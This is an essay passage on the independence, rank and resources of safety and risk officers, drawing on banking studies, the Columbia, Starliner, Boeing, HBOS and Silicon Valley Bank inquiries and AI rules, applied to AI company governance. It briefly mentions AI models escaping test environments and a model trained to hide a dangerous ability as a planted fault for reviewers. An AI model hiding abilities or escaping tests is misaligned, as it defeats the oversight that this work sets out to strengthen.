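This is a problem for some of the simplest remedies at AI companies. A safety officer who sells all their shares but still helps write the case for a launch may continue to see the launch from the company's side. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), for example, approves a Risk Report that must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. It would help if someone who never argued for the launch estimated the risk before reading the company's estimate.

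The third experiment also bears on the complaint that METR's evaluators have friends at the companies they assess. Some agents never met their clients, some sat next to them, and some chatted with them for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. The differences in bias weren't statistically significant. But a short chat creates a much weaker tie than living with someone or working with them for years, so the result is only weak evidence against the complaint.

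The results of the experiments in Gujarat and the United States may seem to conflict on whether incentives can cure bias, probably because the tasks were different. Pollution in a water sample can be measured with an instrument and checked by a second person, while the value of a company is a matter of judgment. AI safety work involves both measurement and judgment, so assigned evaluators and repeated tests should do more to stop staff from misreporting a test score than to stop them from sincerely deciding that the remaining risk is acceptable.

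### An index of bank risk officers' power

Nobody has assigned chief risk officers (CROs) to banks at random, so the evidence about them comes from comparing banks that made different choices. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American banking groups, which held 78% of the country's banking assets in 2007. They collected six facts about each bank for each year from 1994 to 2009:

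- whether it had a CRO or someone with an equivalent job
- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was one of the five best-paid executives
- how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board committee in charge of risk had an independent director with experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's

They combined these facts into a risk management index using principal component analysis, which weights each item by how it varies with the others, so they did not have to decide which items mattered most.

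The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days, or about 12 days a year. The average was 4.7%. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the following year was between 5.4% and 13.2% lower, depending on the method. The average loss on those days would therefore fall from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%, which is a real improvement but not enough to save a bank that was close to failure.

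Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the financial crisis. Their tail risk was about 11% lower for each standard deviation increase in the index. The results for share returns and tail risk held when Ellul and Yerramilli added ten investment banks and similar firms, including Lehman Brothers.

By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer (CRO), up from 40% in 1994. Having a CRO therefore can't explain why some banks did much better than others in the crisis, though the CRO's rank and pay might. Likewise, an AI company that announces it has appointed a safety officer reveals very little until it says how senior the officer is.

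The pay data is incomplete because American companies have to disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives, and the chief risk officer (CRO) was one of them in only about a fifth of cases. For most of the rest, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that the CRO earned slightly less than the fifth-best-paid executive. They argue that this probably overstates the pay of weak risk officers and so makes any benefit harder to find.

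### Cautious banks may choose strong risk officers

The most serious objection is that cautious banks may both take fewer risks and appoint powerful risk officers. If so, giving a reckless bank a powerful risk officer might achieve nothing. But a bank that plans to take big risks may also appoint a powerful risk officer to manage them, which would make such officers look less useful than they are.

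Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of each in what banks did after Russia's 1998 financial crisis. If banks chose their controls to match their risks, those that suffered most should have strengthened their controls most. But the banks with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker controls than the others in later years and didn't catch up. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly stable, which strengthens the objection.

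They tried two ways to address this problem. One was to compare each bank with itself in other years, which removes any lasting difference in culture. The link between the index and tail risk remained and was stronger. But this comparison can't rule out the possibility that a bank became more cautious and then both cut its risks and promoted its risk officer.

Ellul and Yerramilli also looked for something that changed a bank's controls without changing its appetite for risk. They used the amount by which other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000, which could have influenced a bank's own controls but shouldn't otherwise have affected its risks years later. Stronger controls were again linked to lower risk. But banks of similar size often compete in the same markets and face the same regulators, so their decisions could be connected in other ways. Ellul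 and Yerramilli claim only that changes in banks' risk preferences can't explain the whole effect, which seems fair.

It is also unclear which part of the index matters. When the index was split into the CRO's relative pay and the quality of the committee's oversight, lower tail risk in the crisis was associated mainly with the committee's oversight, and higher profits with the CRO's pay. In comparisons of each bank with itself over time, neither part alone had a statistically significant link with tail risk. A company can't conclude from this that raising its safety officer's pay would make it safer.

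In a draft, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) reported that banks with a high index had held fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, which would have been good evidence of how risk officers helped. In the 2012 version, the difference was no longer significant once they allowed for the very largest banks holding disproportionately more of these securities. The index was still linked to tail risk, but the most obvious explanation for that link no longer had good support.

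Banks with stronger controls, as measured by the index, had better share returns during the crisis but not in ordinary years. Investors apparently didn't value the controls until they needed them. If AI is similar, shareholders may not reward a company for having a powerful safety officer until something goes badly wrong.

### Risk officers who report to the board

A chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive may find it hard to tell the board that the chief executive is taking too much risk. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined whether the reporting line affected American banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. They used 2006 data on the banks, so that reactions to the crisis couldn't affect the data.

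Banks whose chief risk officer (CRO) reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and profits than other banks, while those whose CRO reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Supporters of a direct line to the board could reasonably cite this result in arguments about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, whose reporting line the company's policy doesn't specify.

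The result rests on so few banks that one bank's bad luck could have changed it a lot. The sample had 372 banks, but the researchers could establish the reporting line for only 85. Of those, seven had a CRO who reported to the board and six had one who reported to the chief executive. The average bank among the 85 lost about 26% of its share value. If one of the seven had lost 90% instead of 26%, the average for that group would have been about nine percentage points worse.

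Banks also choose whether their risk officer reports directly to the board. A board that wants this probably cares more about risk than most and might have kept the bank out of trouble anyway. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid way to separate the effect of the reporting line from the effect of the board's concern about risk.

Banks with a CRO on the executive board, or with a committee devoted to risk, had no better share returns than other banks. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ellul and Yerramilli, whose index also measured the officer's pay and how often the committee met. But it is another reason not to give a company much credit just for having a committee.

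A direct reporting line to the board costs almost nothing, so weak evidence may be enough to justify one, though it wouldn't justify an expensive reform.

### Independent boards in the financial crisis

Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012) studied 296 financial firms in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse share returns during the financial crisis, contrary to what the results on reporting lines might suggest. The sample included banks, brokers and insurers with assets of more than $10 billion. Accounting Today's *Independent boards not all they're cracked up to be* gives the period as January 2007 to September 2008.

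One explanation is that outside directors didn't understand the business and failed to see the danger. Another, from Erkens and colleagues, is that firms with more independent boards raised more capital by selling new shares during the crisis, which made the firms safer for their lenders but cost existing shareholders money.

A simplified example illustrates how this works. A bank owes 90, and its assets are equally likely to end up worth 110 or 80. If they are worth 110, the lenders get their 90 and the shareholders keep 20. If they are worth 80, the lenders get 80 and the shareholders get nothing. Now suppose the bank sells new shares for 10 and keeps the cash. It can repay the 90 in either case, and there is an equal chance that 30 or nothing will be left for the old and new shareholders together. On average, the claims are worth:

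| | Lenders | Existing shareholders | New shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the share sale | 85 | 10 | – |
| After the share sale | 90 | 5 | 10 |

The existing shareholders lose half their money, but the risk that the bank can't repay its lenders falls from 50% to zero. Anyone who judged the board by the share price would call this a failure, even though the bank's depositors are safer.

If this explanation is right, the independent boards were doing much of what the public would want from them. The study period may also make them look worse than they were. It ended in September 2008, soon after Lehman Brothers collapsed, so it included the cost of raising capital early but little of the later benefit. An earlier version of the paper, *Corporate Governance in the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*, used 306 firms and found that more independent boards were also more likely to use their strongest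 power, replacing the chief executive, after large losses.

Other studies of bank boards have mixed results. Among 72 listed European banks, those with more independent boards also had worse returns in the crisis. But research by Cornett and others, as described by Aebi and colleagues, found the reverse among about 300 American banks. Differences in the samples may explain some of the disagreement, and firms that regulators already worried about may have appointed more outside directors before the crisis.

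The evidence on expertise is also mixed. The European banks that did better had more banking experts among their supervisory directors, but Aebi and colleagues found worse returns at American banks where more directors had a background in finance. They also cite research finding that boards with more financial experts took more risk before the crisis. An expert can understand a danger and still think it is worth accepting. AI specialists on a safety board would probably spot weak tests more often than its other members, but some might also share the industry's confidence that it can manage the risks.

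For AI companies, the lesson about measurement is probably more useful than the one about boards. A safety committee that delays a profitable model will usually reduce the company's value, at least for a while, so researchers who judged committees by profits or share prices would give the worst ratings to those that did their job.

### When outside directors can learn enough to help

Researchers can also use changes in the law to get around the problem of companies choosing their own directors. After the Enron accounting scandal, American law and stock exchange rules forced some companies to appoint more outside directors. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) compared these companies with others that already met the new rules.

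Companies that outsiders could easily learn about performed better after adding outside directors, while those that were hard to learn about performed worse. The measures of how easy a company was to learn about included the number of stock market analysts following it and the accuracy of their forecasts.

This is better evidence than a simple comparison of boards, because new rules forced the companies to change. It is weaker than a randomized experiment, because the companies that didn't already meet the rules may have differed from the rest in other ways. The new laws also brought heavy accounting costs, which were probably hardest on small companies that few analysts followed. Those costs, rather than the new directors, could have caused some of the poor performance.

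Still, the result fits Adams and Ferreira's model and the earlier prediction that independence helps most where overseers can get information without management's cooperation. That information seems hard to get at an AI company, because outsiders can't test an unreleased model without the company's permission and few could interpret the results. Adding another independent director to the OpenAI Foundation's board might therefore do less good than giving the existing ones staff who can run tests.

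But Duchin and colleagues also measured success by company performance, so an outside director who slowed down a profitable but dangerous project would count as evidence against independence.

### Too few companies and no agreed measure

Researchers can't simply repeat these studies on AI companies. Suppose a company with a weak overseer has a 10% chance of a serious safety failure each year, and a strong overseer halves this to 5%. That would be a very valuable improvement, but to have an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual statistical test, researchers would need about 430 years of company records with strong overseers and another 430 with weak ones. With five companies of each kind, collecting these records would take 86 years.

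The bank researchers partly avoided this problem by using share prices, which can be measured every trading day even if a bank never fails. Similar research on AI companies would need events frequent enough to count, such as models escaping from a test environment, safeguards failing or required tests being skipped. Companies would have to define and report these events in the same way, because otherwise the company that reported most honestly would look the most dangerous.

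AI safety also has no equivalent of a pollution reading. The colleges in Gujarat took the same samples in the same places as the auditors, so a large difference between their readings meant somebody was probably wrong. Two competent teams can test the same AI model and disagree because one was better at drawing out its abilities. Even if they agree on a test score, that doesn't establish how dangerous the model is.

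Manipulation is also harder to spot when there is only one estimate. The suspicious cluster of readings just below the pollution limit stood out because there were hundreds of readings. Anthropic gave a single estimate when it reported that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two, close to its threshold. An estimate can fall just below a threshold for innocent reasons, and no one can tell from that number alone whether it was manipulated.

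An experiment inside one company would be much more practical, because a company has only a few models but runs a huge number of tests. It could randomly assign each test to a reviewer from the product team or from an outside organisation. A third team could then repeat a fifth of the tests without warning. If the product team's reviewers missed more problems than the outside reviewers, the company would have direct evidence of how much independence improves reviews.

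The company could also plant known faults, such as a test report with an important result missing or a model trained to hide a dangerous ability, and count how many each group of reviewers found. If the more independent reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted faults and the others caught 40, that would be more convincing evidence about that company than anything in the banking research. But the company can only plant kinds of faults that somebody has already thought of, so a reviewer who learned to find them all might still miss a new kind. Reporting a fault the week before a launch also takes much more courage than finding one in an experiment.

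## What inquiries into accidents and bank failures found about safety and risk functions

After a fatal accident or a bank failure, investigators can read the emails, question the managers and work out who knew about the danger and when. They can study people who had to object under pressure that no experiment with planted faults can reproduce. Four official inquiries each bear on one feature of an overseer: resources at NASA, the reporting line at Boeing, seniority at the British bank HBOS, and a vacant post at Silicon Valley Bank. These four are a biased sample because they all followed serious failures, but in a fifth case NASA decided not to risk a crew.

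### NASA's safety staff and the shuttle programme's money

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Sixteen days later, during re-entry, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

NASA's headquarters safety office set policy and signed the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly, but most safety work happened at NASA's centres, where the shuttle programme bought safety services out of its own budget. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) objects that the programme was paying the salaries of the people who were supposed to check it. One manager at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters, and was required to independently assess his own activities.

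NASA had already received this criticism after the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, when a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created an office within months but didn't give it that authority, and safety staff still depended on the programmes they oversaw for funding. Even after government auditors concluded in 1990 that NASA still lacked "an independent and effective safety organization", NASA didn't centralise the funding.

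Engineers spotted the foam strike the day after Columbia's launch and wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but nobody took any. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for images and at least eight other missed opportunities. In one of these, a manager phoned the Defense Department, which began looking for suitable cameras until Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had the search stopped. Michael Card, from the headquarters safety office, discussed getting images with two safety colleagues, without result. A week later he raised the matter with the head of space flight, who would accept military help only if it didn't interfere with other work.

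Managers wanted the engineers to prove that the pictures were necessary, which the engineers could not do without the pictures. They had to estimate the damage with a model designed for objects about 400 times smaller than the foam. Their 40-minute briefing became a three-minute item at the managers' meeting, and the safety staff were "largely silent" at the meetings. An AI safety team can face the same problem as the engineers if it has to justify extra computing time before it can run the test that would justify it.

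The refused requests and the funding arrangement are well documented, but it is harder to establish why the safety staff kept quiet. The board blamed their lack of independent resources. That is plausible, but most managers had long regarded foam as a maintenance problem, and independently funded staff might have believed this too. Headquarters had also sent managers a screensaver counting down to a space station launch in February 2004, but the board wrote only that this deadline "may well have subtly influenced" how they handled the foam.

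The danger looks more obvious now than it did then. NASA was tracking 4,222 hazards in its most serious category, where a failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on at least six earlier flights, and all six had landed safely. A safety officer who stopped every flight with a known hazard would have grounded the shuttle permanently. The board remarked that these launches can be compared to Russian roulette only in hindsight. This is a fair defence of the earlier launches, but a much weaker defence of the refusal to get pictures, which would have cost very little.

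### The technical authority and what became of it

The board recommended that NASA move control of technical requirements from the people responsible for cost and schedule to an independent engineering authority. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Only the authority could waive a requirement, and headquarters would pay for it directly.

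The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed to organisations that already worked this way. The US Navy's reactor programme, whose director serves at least eight years, had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks Air Force launches, reported that 2.9% of those launches failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. However, the board chose these organisations partly because they had succeeded, and the two sets of launches may have differed in many ways besides who checked them.

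NASA followed the recommendation at first. Its officials said they had created an independently funded authority to instil an engineering "conscience", according to Government Executive's *Management Makeover* (2005). NASA's chief engineer gave experts warrants over a system, such as propulsion, or over an engineering discipline. Headquarters paid for their time from a pooled fund. On questions of human safety, a warrant holder had as much authority as a programme manager, and headquarters settled disagreements between the two. NASA also set up an Engineering and Safety Center that could bring in experts from across the country.

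The separate network of warrant holders lasted about a year before a new administrator began moving its authority back into NASA's existing engineering departments. Programme managers still couldn't change the technical requirements for safe operation, and engineers still answered to the administrator through a separate chain of command. A NASA administrator argued in ASK Magazine (2013) that without this separation, either cost and schedule or technical perfection would always dominate.

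The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011 and never lost another crew. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was already

(1 − 2/113)²² ≈ 68%

### Boeing engineers who approve designs for the regulator

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets aircraft manufacturers do some of its certification work under supervision. Engineers employed by Boeing, called unit members, approve designs on the FAA's behalf. They know the aircraft much better than most government inspectors could, but their managers want the aircraft approved.

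Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress then passed a law requiring an expert review of this arrangement (Forecast International, *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing’s Safety Culture*, 2024). The panel included people from NASA, the FAA, labour unions, airlines and other manufacturers (FAA, *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*).

By the time the panel reported in February 2024, Boeing had changed how it managed the engineers, which the panel thought had left fewer opportunities to interfere with them or retaliate against them. But Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024) quotes the panel's warning that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings, which help decide who goes on temporary leave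 when the company cuts costs. An engineer with full authority to refuse a design could still worry that doing so would hurt their furlough ranking.

The panel went beyond finding an opportunity for retaliation and concluded that this opportunity affected how well the engineers did their delegated work. The finding isn't about a particular lost warning, and the opportunity doesn't prove that managers retaliated, let alone that they did so often. The panel's conclusion seems right and fits Tirole's model, but it is hard to prove because silence leaves no documents for investigators to find.

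The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing. The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepts all of them and says the agency is tracking their completion.

Having a safety officer report to the board may not be enough to make the officer independent at an AI company. The officer still has reason to be careful about challenging executives if the chief executive sets the officer's bonus or a product executive helps decide whom to lay off. The board would also need to control the officer's pay and dismissal.

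### The risk manager HBOS removed

HBOS was one of Britain's largest banks when it needed a rescue in 2008. It had a board, risk committees and a group risk function meant to oversee the lending divisions. Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk, which checked whether the bank followed regulators' rules. By his own account, he warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was too strong. HBOS dismissed him several years before the rescue.

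In an account published by Kamakura Corporation, Moore says his replacement as HBOS's senior risk executive had mainly been a sales manager and had never worked in risk management. Moore is not a neutral witness to his own dismissal, but he also writes that HBOS eventually compensated him fairly and that the people involved usually had good intentions, so he doesn't seem to be trying to make them look as bad as possible.

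*'An accident waiting to happen'* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' report on the failure of HBOS, found that the bank's risk function had low status compared with the lending divisions and that successive heads of risk lacked the experience to challenge them. Corporate Law and Governance (2013) quotes the commission's description of the board as "a model of self-delusion, of the triumph of process over purpose". After Moore left, HBOS could keep the title, the committees and the reports, so anyone looking at an organisation chart would have seen little change.

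Some of the commission's conclusions are about what would have happened in other circumstances. UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”* (2013) gives the commission's estimate that losses in the Corporate, International and Treasury divisions would have made the bank insolvent even without its funding problems. The estimate may well be right, but it was never tested because the bank was rescued.

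HBOS might have failed even if it had listened to Moore. His job was regulatory compliance, and the losses that sank the bank came largely from bad corporate loans, which his team might not have caught. His dismissal may have done more damage by showing the remaining risk staff what could happen to people who objected.

The commission criticised regulators for failing to impose penalties that would deter other bankers, and promised to return to the subject in its final report. Penalties after a failure give executives a reason to listen to a risk officer, but do little to help an officer the executives have already replaced.

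### Eight months without a chief risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank, which served many technology companies, collapsed in March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Worried depositors then withdrew their money faster than the bank could pay.

Silicon Valley Bank's chief risk officer post was vacant for most of 2022. Insurance Journal's *SVB’s Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus in Fed Probe* (2023) reports that Laura Izurieta stopped doing the job in April and left the company in October. Her successor, Kim Olson, started in December and worked from New York, across the country from most of the bank's other executives. These dates imply a gap of about eight months, although The San Francisco Standard (2023) puts it at roughly a year.

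In April 2022 the bank also changed an assumption about how long depositors would leave their money in their accounts. This made its interest-rate risk look smaller without reducing it. A strong risk officer should have challenged the change.

In its official review (2023), the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, put the failure of the bank's board and managers to control their risks first among the causes. It also blamed its own supervisors, who had identified weaknesses but hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them. The San Francisco Standard adds that executives' pay depended on short-term profits and the share price and included no incentives for managing risk.

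Whether the vacancy caused the failure is less clear. The bank had bought most of the bonds before April 2022, so a risk officer who started that month would have had to persuade executives to sell them at a loss or pay to hedge them, and the executives had little financial reason to agree. The empty post looks more like a sign of how little the bank valued risk control, though filling it might have helped.

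People also disagreed about the remedy. The Fed concluded that stricter requirements might not have saved Silicon Valley Bank but would probably have made it more resilient. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that supervisors already had considerable tools but used them badly, paying too much attention to how the bank was managed and too little to core financial risks. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Fed's inspector general, recommended guidance that would make supervisors assess both future risks and relevant financial indicators. This second review was useful because the Fed had judged its own work in the first.

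An AI company could prevent a gap like this with fairly little effort by naming a deputy safety officer in advance and ruling out major launches while both posts are vacant. Managers who wanted to launch would then have a strong reason to fill a post quickly, although they might also be tempted to choose someone agreeable.

### The capsule that NASA flew home empty

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station. Several of its thrusters failed on the way, and NASA spent the summer studying the problem to decide whether the two should return in the same capsule.

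Russ DeLoach, NASA's chief of safety, told The Space Review that officials asked one another whether they had enough data to make a good decision. He thought most people answered that they needed "a little more work". Steve Stich, who managed the programme for NASA, described the discussions as tense but not heated. According to NASA officials, the final decision to fly the capsule home without a crew was unanimous.

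Starliner landed safely in September, but another part of its propulsion system failed on the way down. Wilmore and Williams returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March. NASASpaceflight (2026) treats that failure as confirmation that NASA decided correctly. That is also hindsight, although it favours caution. The capsule did land, so a crew on board would probably have survived. NASA was right because it couldn't explain the thruster problems well enough when it had to decide, regardless of whether anything else failed later.

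In this case, safety concerns stopped a risky plan, but it doesn't clearly show that a veto works, because the safety staff were part of a unanimous final decision and didn't have to overrule anyone. NASA also had unusually good alternatives, since the capsule could stay docked while engineers ran more tests, and SpaceX could bring the crew home. AI companies can often do something similar by selling an older model while they test a new one.

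NASA's own investigation makes this look like less of a success. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* describes safety engineers being berated and managers ignoring dissent. NASA didn't initially classify the flight as a mishap, although its costs were more than 100 times the $2 million threshold for the most serious category. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, attributed this to concern about the programme's reputation. The Space Review reports that he told staff the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership.

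Michael Roberto, a management scholar who had studied the Columbia accident, saw many of the same problems. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, Roberto (2026) recalls how hard it had been for Columbia's engineers to share bad news. More than 20 years of reform evidently hadn't made it easy. NASA still reached the right decision about the crew, so a good procedure can sometimes work despite bad behaviour, though it would be risky to count on that.

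### How a warning disappears

A study of 72 banks linked powerful risk officers to smaller losses, but such a study can't show what happens to an individual warning inside an organisation. Investigators of the Columbia shuttle accident traced individual warnings and found several ordinary ways they were lost.

The engineers assessing the foam strike sent their request for pictures through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, so managers saw the pictures as something engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed. The team's most important fact was that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the test data, but the team put it at the bottom of a crowded slide. Another engineer, Robert Daugherty, simulated landings with two flat tyres. He sent the favourable results to a wide group but shared the worst ones with only his managers and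 a few colleagues.

The warning could have been lost even if all of these people were honest. Their mistakes also suggest specific remedies that a statistical study of reporting lines would probably miss. An AI company could let testers send urgent requests straight to whoever approves the launch, and require every summary of test results to begin with the worst result.

An inquiry into a failure can't establish how often the same arrangement worked. NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme throughout, and 111 of the first 113 missions returned safely. Nobody knows how many dangers those staff caught, or how a more independent group would have done with the same shuttles.

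A pattern across several failures can mislead for the same reason. Suppose 90% of all organisations have weak overseers, and that strengthening them would make no difference to the number of disasters. If investigators looked at four unrelated disasters, the chance that all four organisations had weak overseers would still be

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

Columbia's investigators nearly made a similar mistake. Five of the seven known cases of foam loss from that part of the tank had happened on Columbia's flights, which at first looked like a trend NASA should have noticed. But cameras had captured that area on 26 of Columbia's 28 missions and on only 14 of the shuttle Discovery's 30, so the investigators decided that the apparent trend probably reflected which shuttles had carried the right cameras. Regulators could reduce the same bias in their evidence by choosing a few uneventful launches each year and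 investigating them as thoroughly as accidents.

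## What laws, experts and outside ratings ask of these functions

More than a decade ago, bank supervisors began writing standards for risk officers in response to failures like that of HBOS. The Basel Committee, made up of central banks and bank supervisors, replaced its guidance from 2010 with *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), which expanded the material on risk functions. These principles aren't law, and each country's authorities decide how to apply them. In February 2026 the committee opened a consultation on a restated version of all its guidance (Basel Committee, 2026). The draft, *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026), describes in detail what a chief risk officer (CRO) should have.

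### A bank's risk officer

At a large bank, the chief risk officer should report directly to the board or its risk committee and be able to meet them without executives present. The board or the committee approves the officer's appointment, dismissal, performance review, pay and budget. If the bank removes the officer, it should announce this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. Such a rule would have made it harder for HBOS to remove Paul Moore quietly.

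The committee also objects to "dual hatting", in which the CRO holds a second senior job, such as chief operating officer. Smaller banks may combine jobs if they can't avoid it and the jobs are compatible. Anthropic is no longer small, and a chief science officer who also served as its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) would be dual hatting.

A footnote in the draft describes a problem that AI companies seem to have overlooked. At some banks the chief risk officer (CRO) sits on the committee that approves loans. This lets the CRO hear about risky loans early, but makes it awkward to criticise a loan later if they approved it. Some banks have therefore found it better to let the CRO veto loans but not approve them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves Risk Reports together with the chief executive, so an RSO who later had doubts about a model would be questioning their own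 decision. With only a veto, the RSO could still stop a launch without having to endorse the case for it.

Banks whose failure could damage the whole financial system should also have a board risk committee. Most of its members should be independent, and its chair shouldn't lead the board or any other committee. Some members need experience of risk management, though not necessarily of the product. Under the same standard, the head of a drug company might qualify for an AI company's risk committee without being able to interpret a model's test results.

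The committee expects a parent company's board to have enough resources to monitor its subsidiaries. The OpenAI Foundation would probably fall short of this if it really has no staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

Words like "sufficient" are open to interpretation, but a bank's supervisor can tell it that four risk staff aren't enough. An AI company that adopted the same principles voluntarily would judge its own compliance.

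### The questions American prosecutors ask

When American prosecutors investigate a company, they look at its compliance programme, the people and procedures meant to stop it from breaking the law. A good programme can help the company avoid charges or pay a smaller fine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) gives prosecutors questions to ask, including several about autonomy and resources:

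- How do the compliance team's pay, rank and access to decision-makers compare with those of other important teams?
- Has the company stopped or changed any deals because compliance staff raised concerns?
- Has it refused their requests for resources, and on what grounds?
- How often do they meet directors, and are senior managers present?
- Does the company use much better technology to find business opportunities than to detect risks?

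These are good questions for an AI company because it can't answer most of them with an organisation chart. Asking about refused requests would have revealed that OpenAI's managers turned down the Superalignment team's requests for computing power. Asking about stopped deals shows whether an officer has real authority or only a title.

The department added questions about AI in September 2024. Prosecutors now ask how a company manages the risk that AI will lead it to break the law, how it limits misuse by insiders, and what standard of human decision-making it compares the AI with. They also ask whether controls keep the AI to its intended purposes. The questions mostly concern companies that use AI in their business or compliance work, so they apply to a bank that uses a chatbot as much as to OpenAI. They don't cover who should approve the release of a powerful new model.

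The Justice Department calls its questions "neither a checklist nor a formula", so a company can't violate them. Prosecutors ask them only when investigating a possible crime, and releasing a dangerous model may not be a crime. The guidance still matters to companies generally, because compliance programmes remain central to a favourable outcome under the department's 2026 policy, according to JD Supra's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

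### Four jobs in the European code

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the most serious risks from their most advanced models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that gives them one way to comply. The code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, divides responsibility for these risks into four jobs:

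1. Oversight: a board committee, or a suitable independent council or board, oversees how the company manages risk.
2. Ownership: the executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates.
3. Support and monitoring: at least one top executive, such as a CRO, supports and monitors this work. That executive must not also be responsible for research or product development.
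4. Assurance: someone such as a head of internal audit tells the overseers whether the arrangements are adequate, with help from outside the company where appropriate.

This is the three-lines system that banks use, with a board committee above it. A chief science officer who served as RSO couldn't do the third job, and neither could the OpenAI vice president who now runs both safety and research. But either company could give that job to another executive, so these titles alone don't put either one in breach.

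The code does not strictly require companies to fill the four jobs, or to have the independent officer and board committee it describes. A company that fills all four, as far as is appropriate to its risks, counts as having met this part of the code, but it can try to meet it in another way. It can also stay out of the code altogether, as Meta did in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers are free to show by other means that they comply with the Act.

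The code requires the boards of companies that sign it to oversee how they allocate staff, money, information and computing power to the people with these four jobs. Naming computing power is an improvement on the older standards, because a safety team can't run its own tests without it. But the code requires only that the resources be "appropriate" to the risks, so a company that promised its safety team 20% of its chips and delivered 1% could argue that 1% was appropriate. The code also doesn't stop management from cutting the budget halfway through the year.

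The chapter also lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns. Such surveys could reveal some of the reluctance to speak up that doesn't appear in public records.

The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. They include requesting information and accessing or recalling models. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $60 billion could be fined up to $1.8 billion.

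The Commission needs enough staff to judge what is "appropriate". The experts who led the drafting of the chapter expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under these rules and supported expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people. That would be about 7 to 20 people per company, which seems enough to question a safety officer properly but not to repeat many of the company's tests.

The public may learn much less than the Commission. Companies must send the Commission their safety frameworks, including how they allocate responsibility, but they need only publish summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

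### California's SB 53

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Morrison Foerster's *At the Frontier* lists the topics that the framework must cover, including "instituting internal governance practices" to make sure the company carries out its own processes. A developer could satisfy this requirement by describing an officer with a veto or a monthly meeting. A California Legislature analysis written before the bill passed confirms that this flexibility was intended, explaining that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks.

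The law requires more than disclosure. A developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A company whose framework requires a safety officer to approve every release can therefore break the law by skipping that approval.

This gives companies a reason to keep their promises about the officer's powers vague, because a precise promise creates a legal risk that a vague one mostly avoids. Anthropic may have kept its scaling policy separate from its compliance framework to stay flexible, as Amodei argued, but a cautious lawyer would probably have recommended the same arrangement.

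SB 53 may help overseers more by protecting whistleblowers. Developers can't retaliate against covered employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously, and must share the reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter. This gives directors some information the chief executive hasn't selected.

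### New York's RAISE Act

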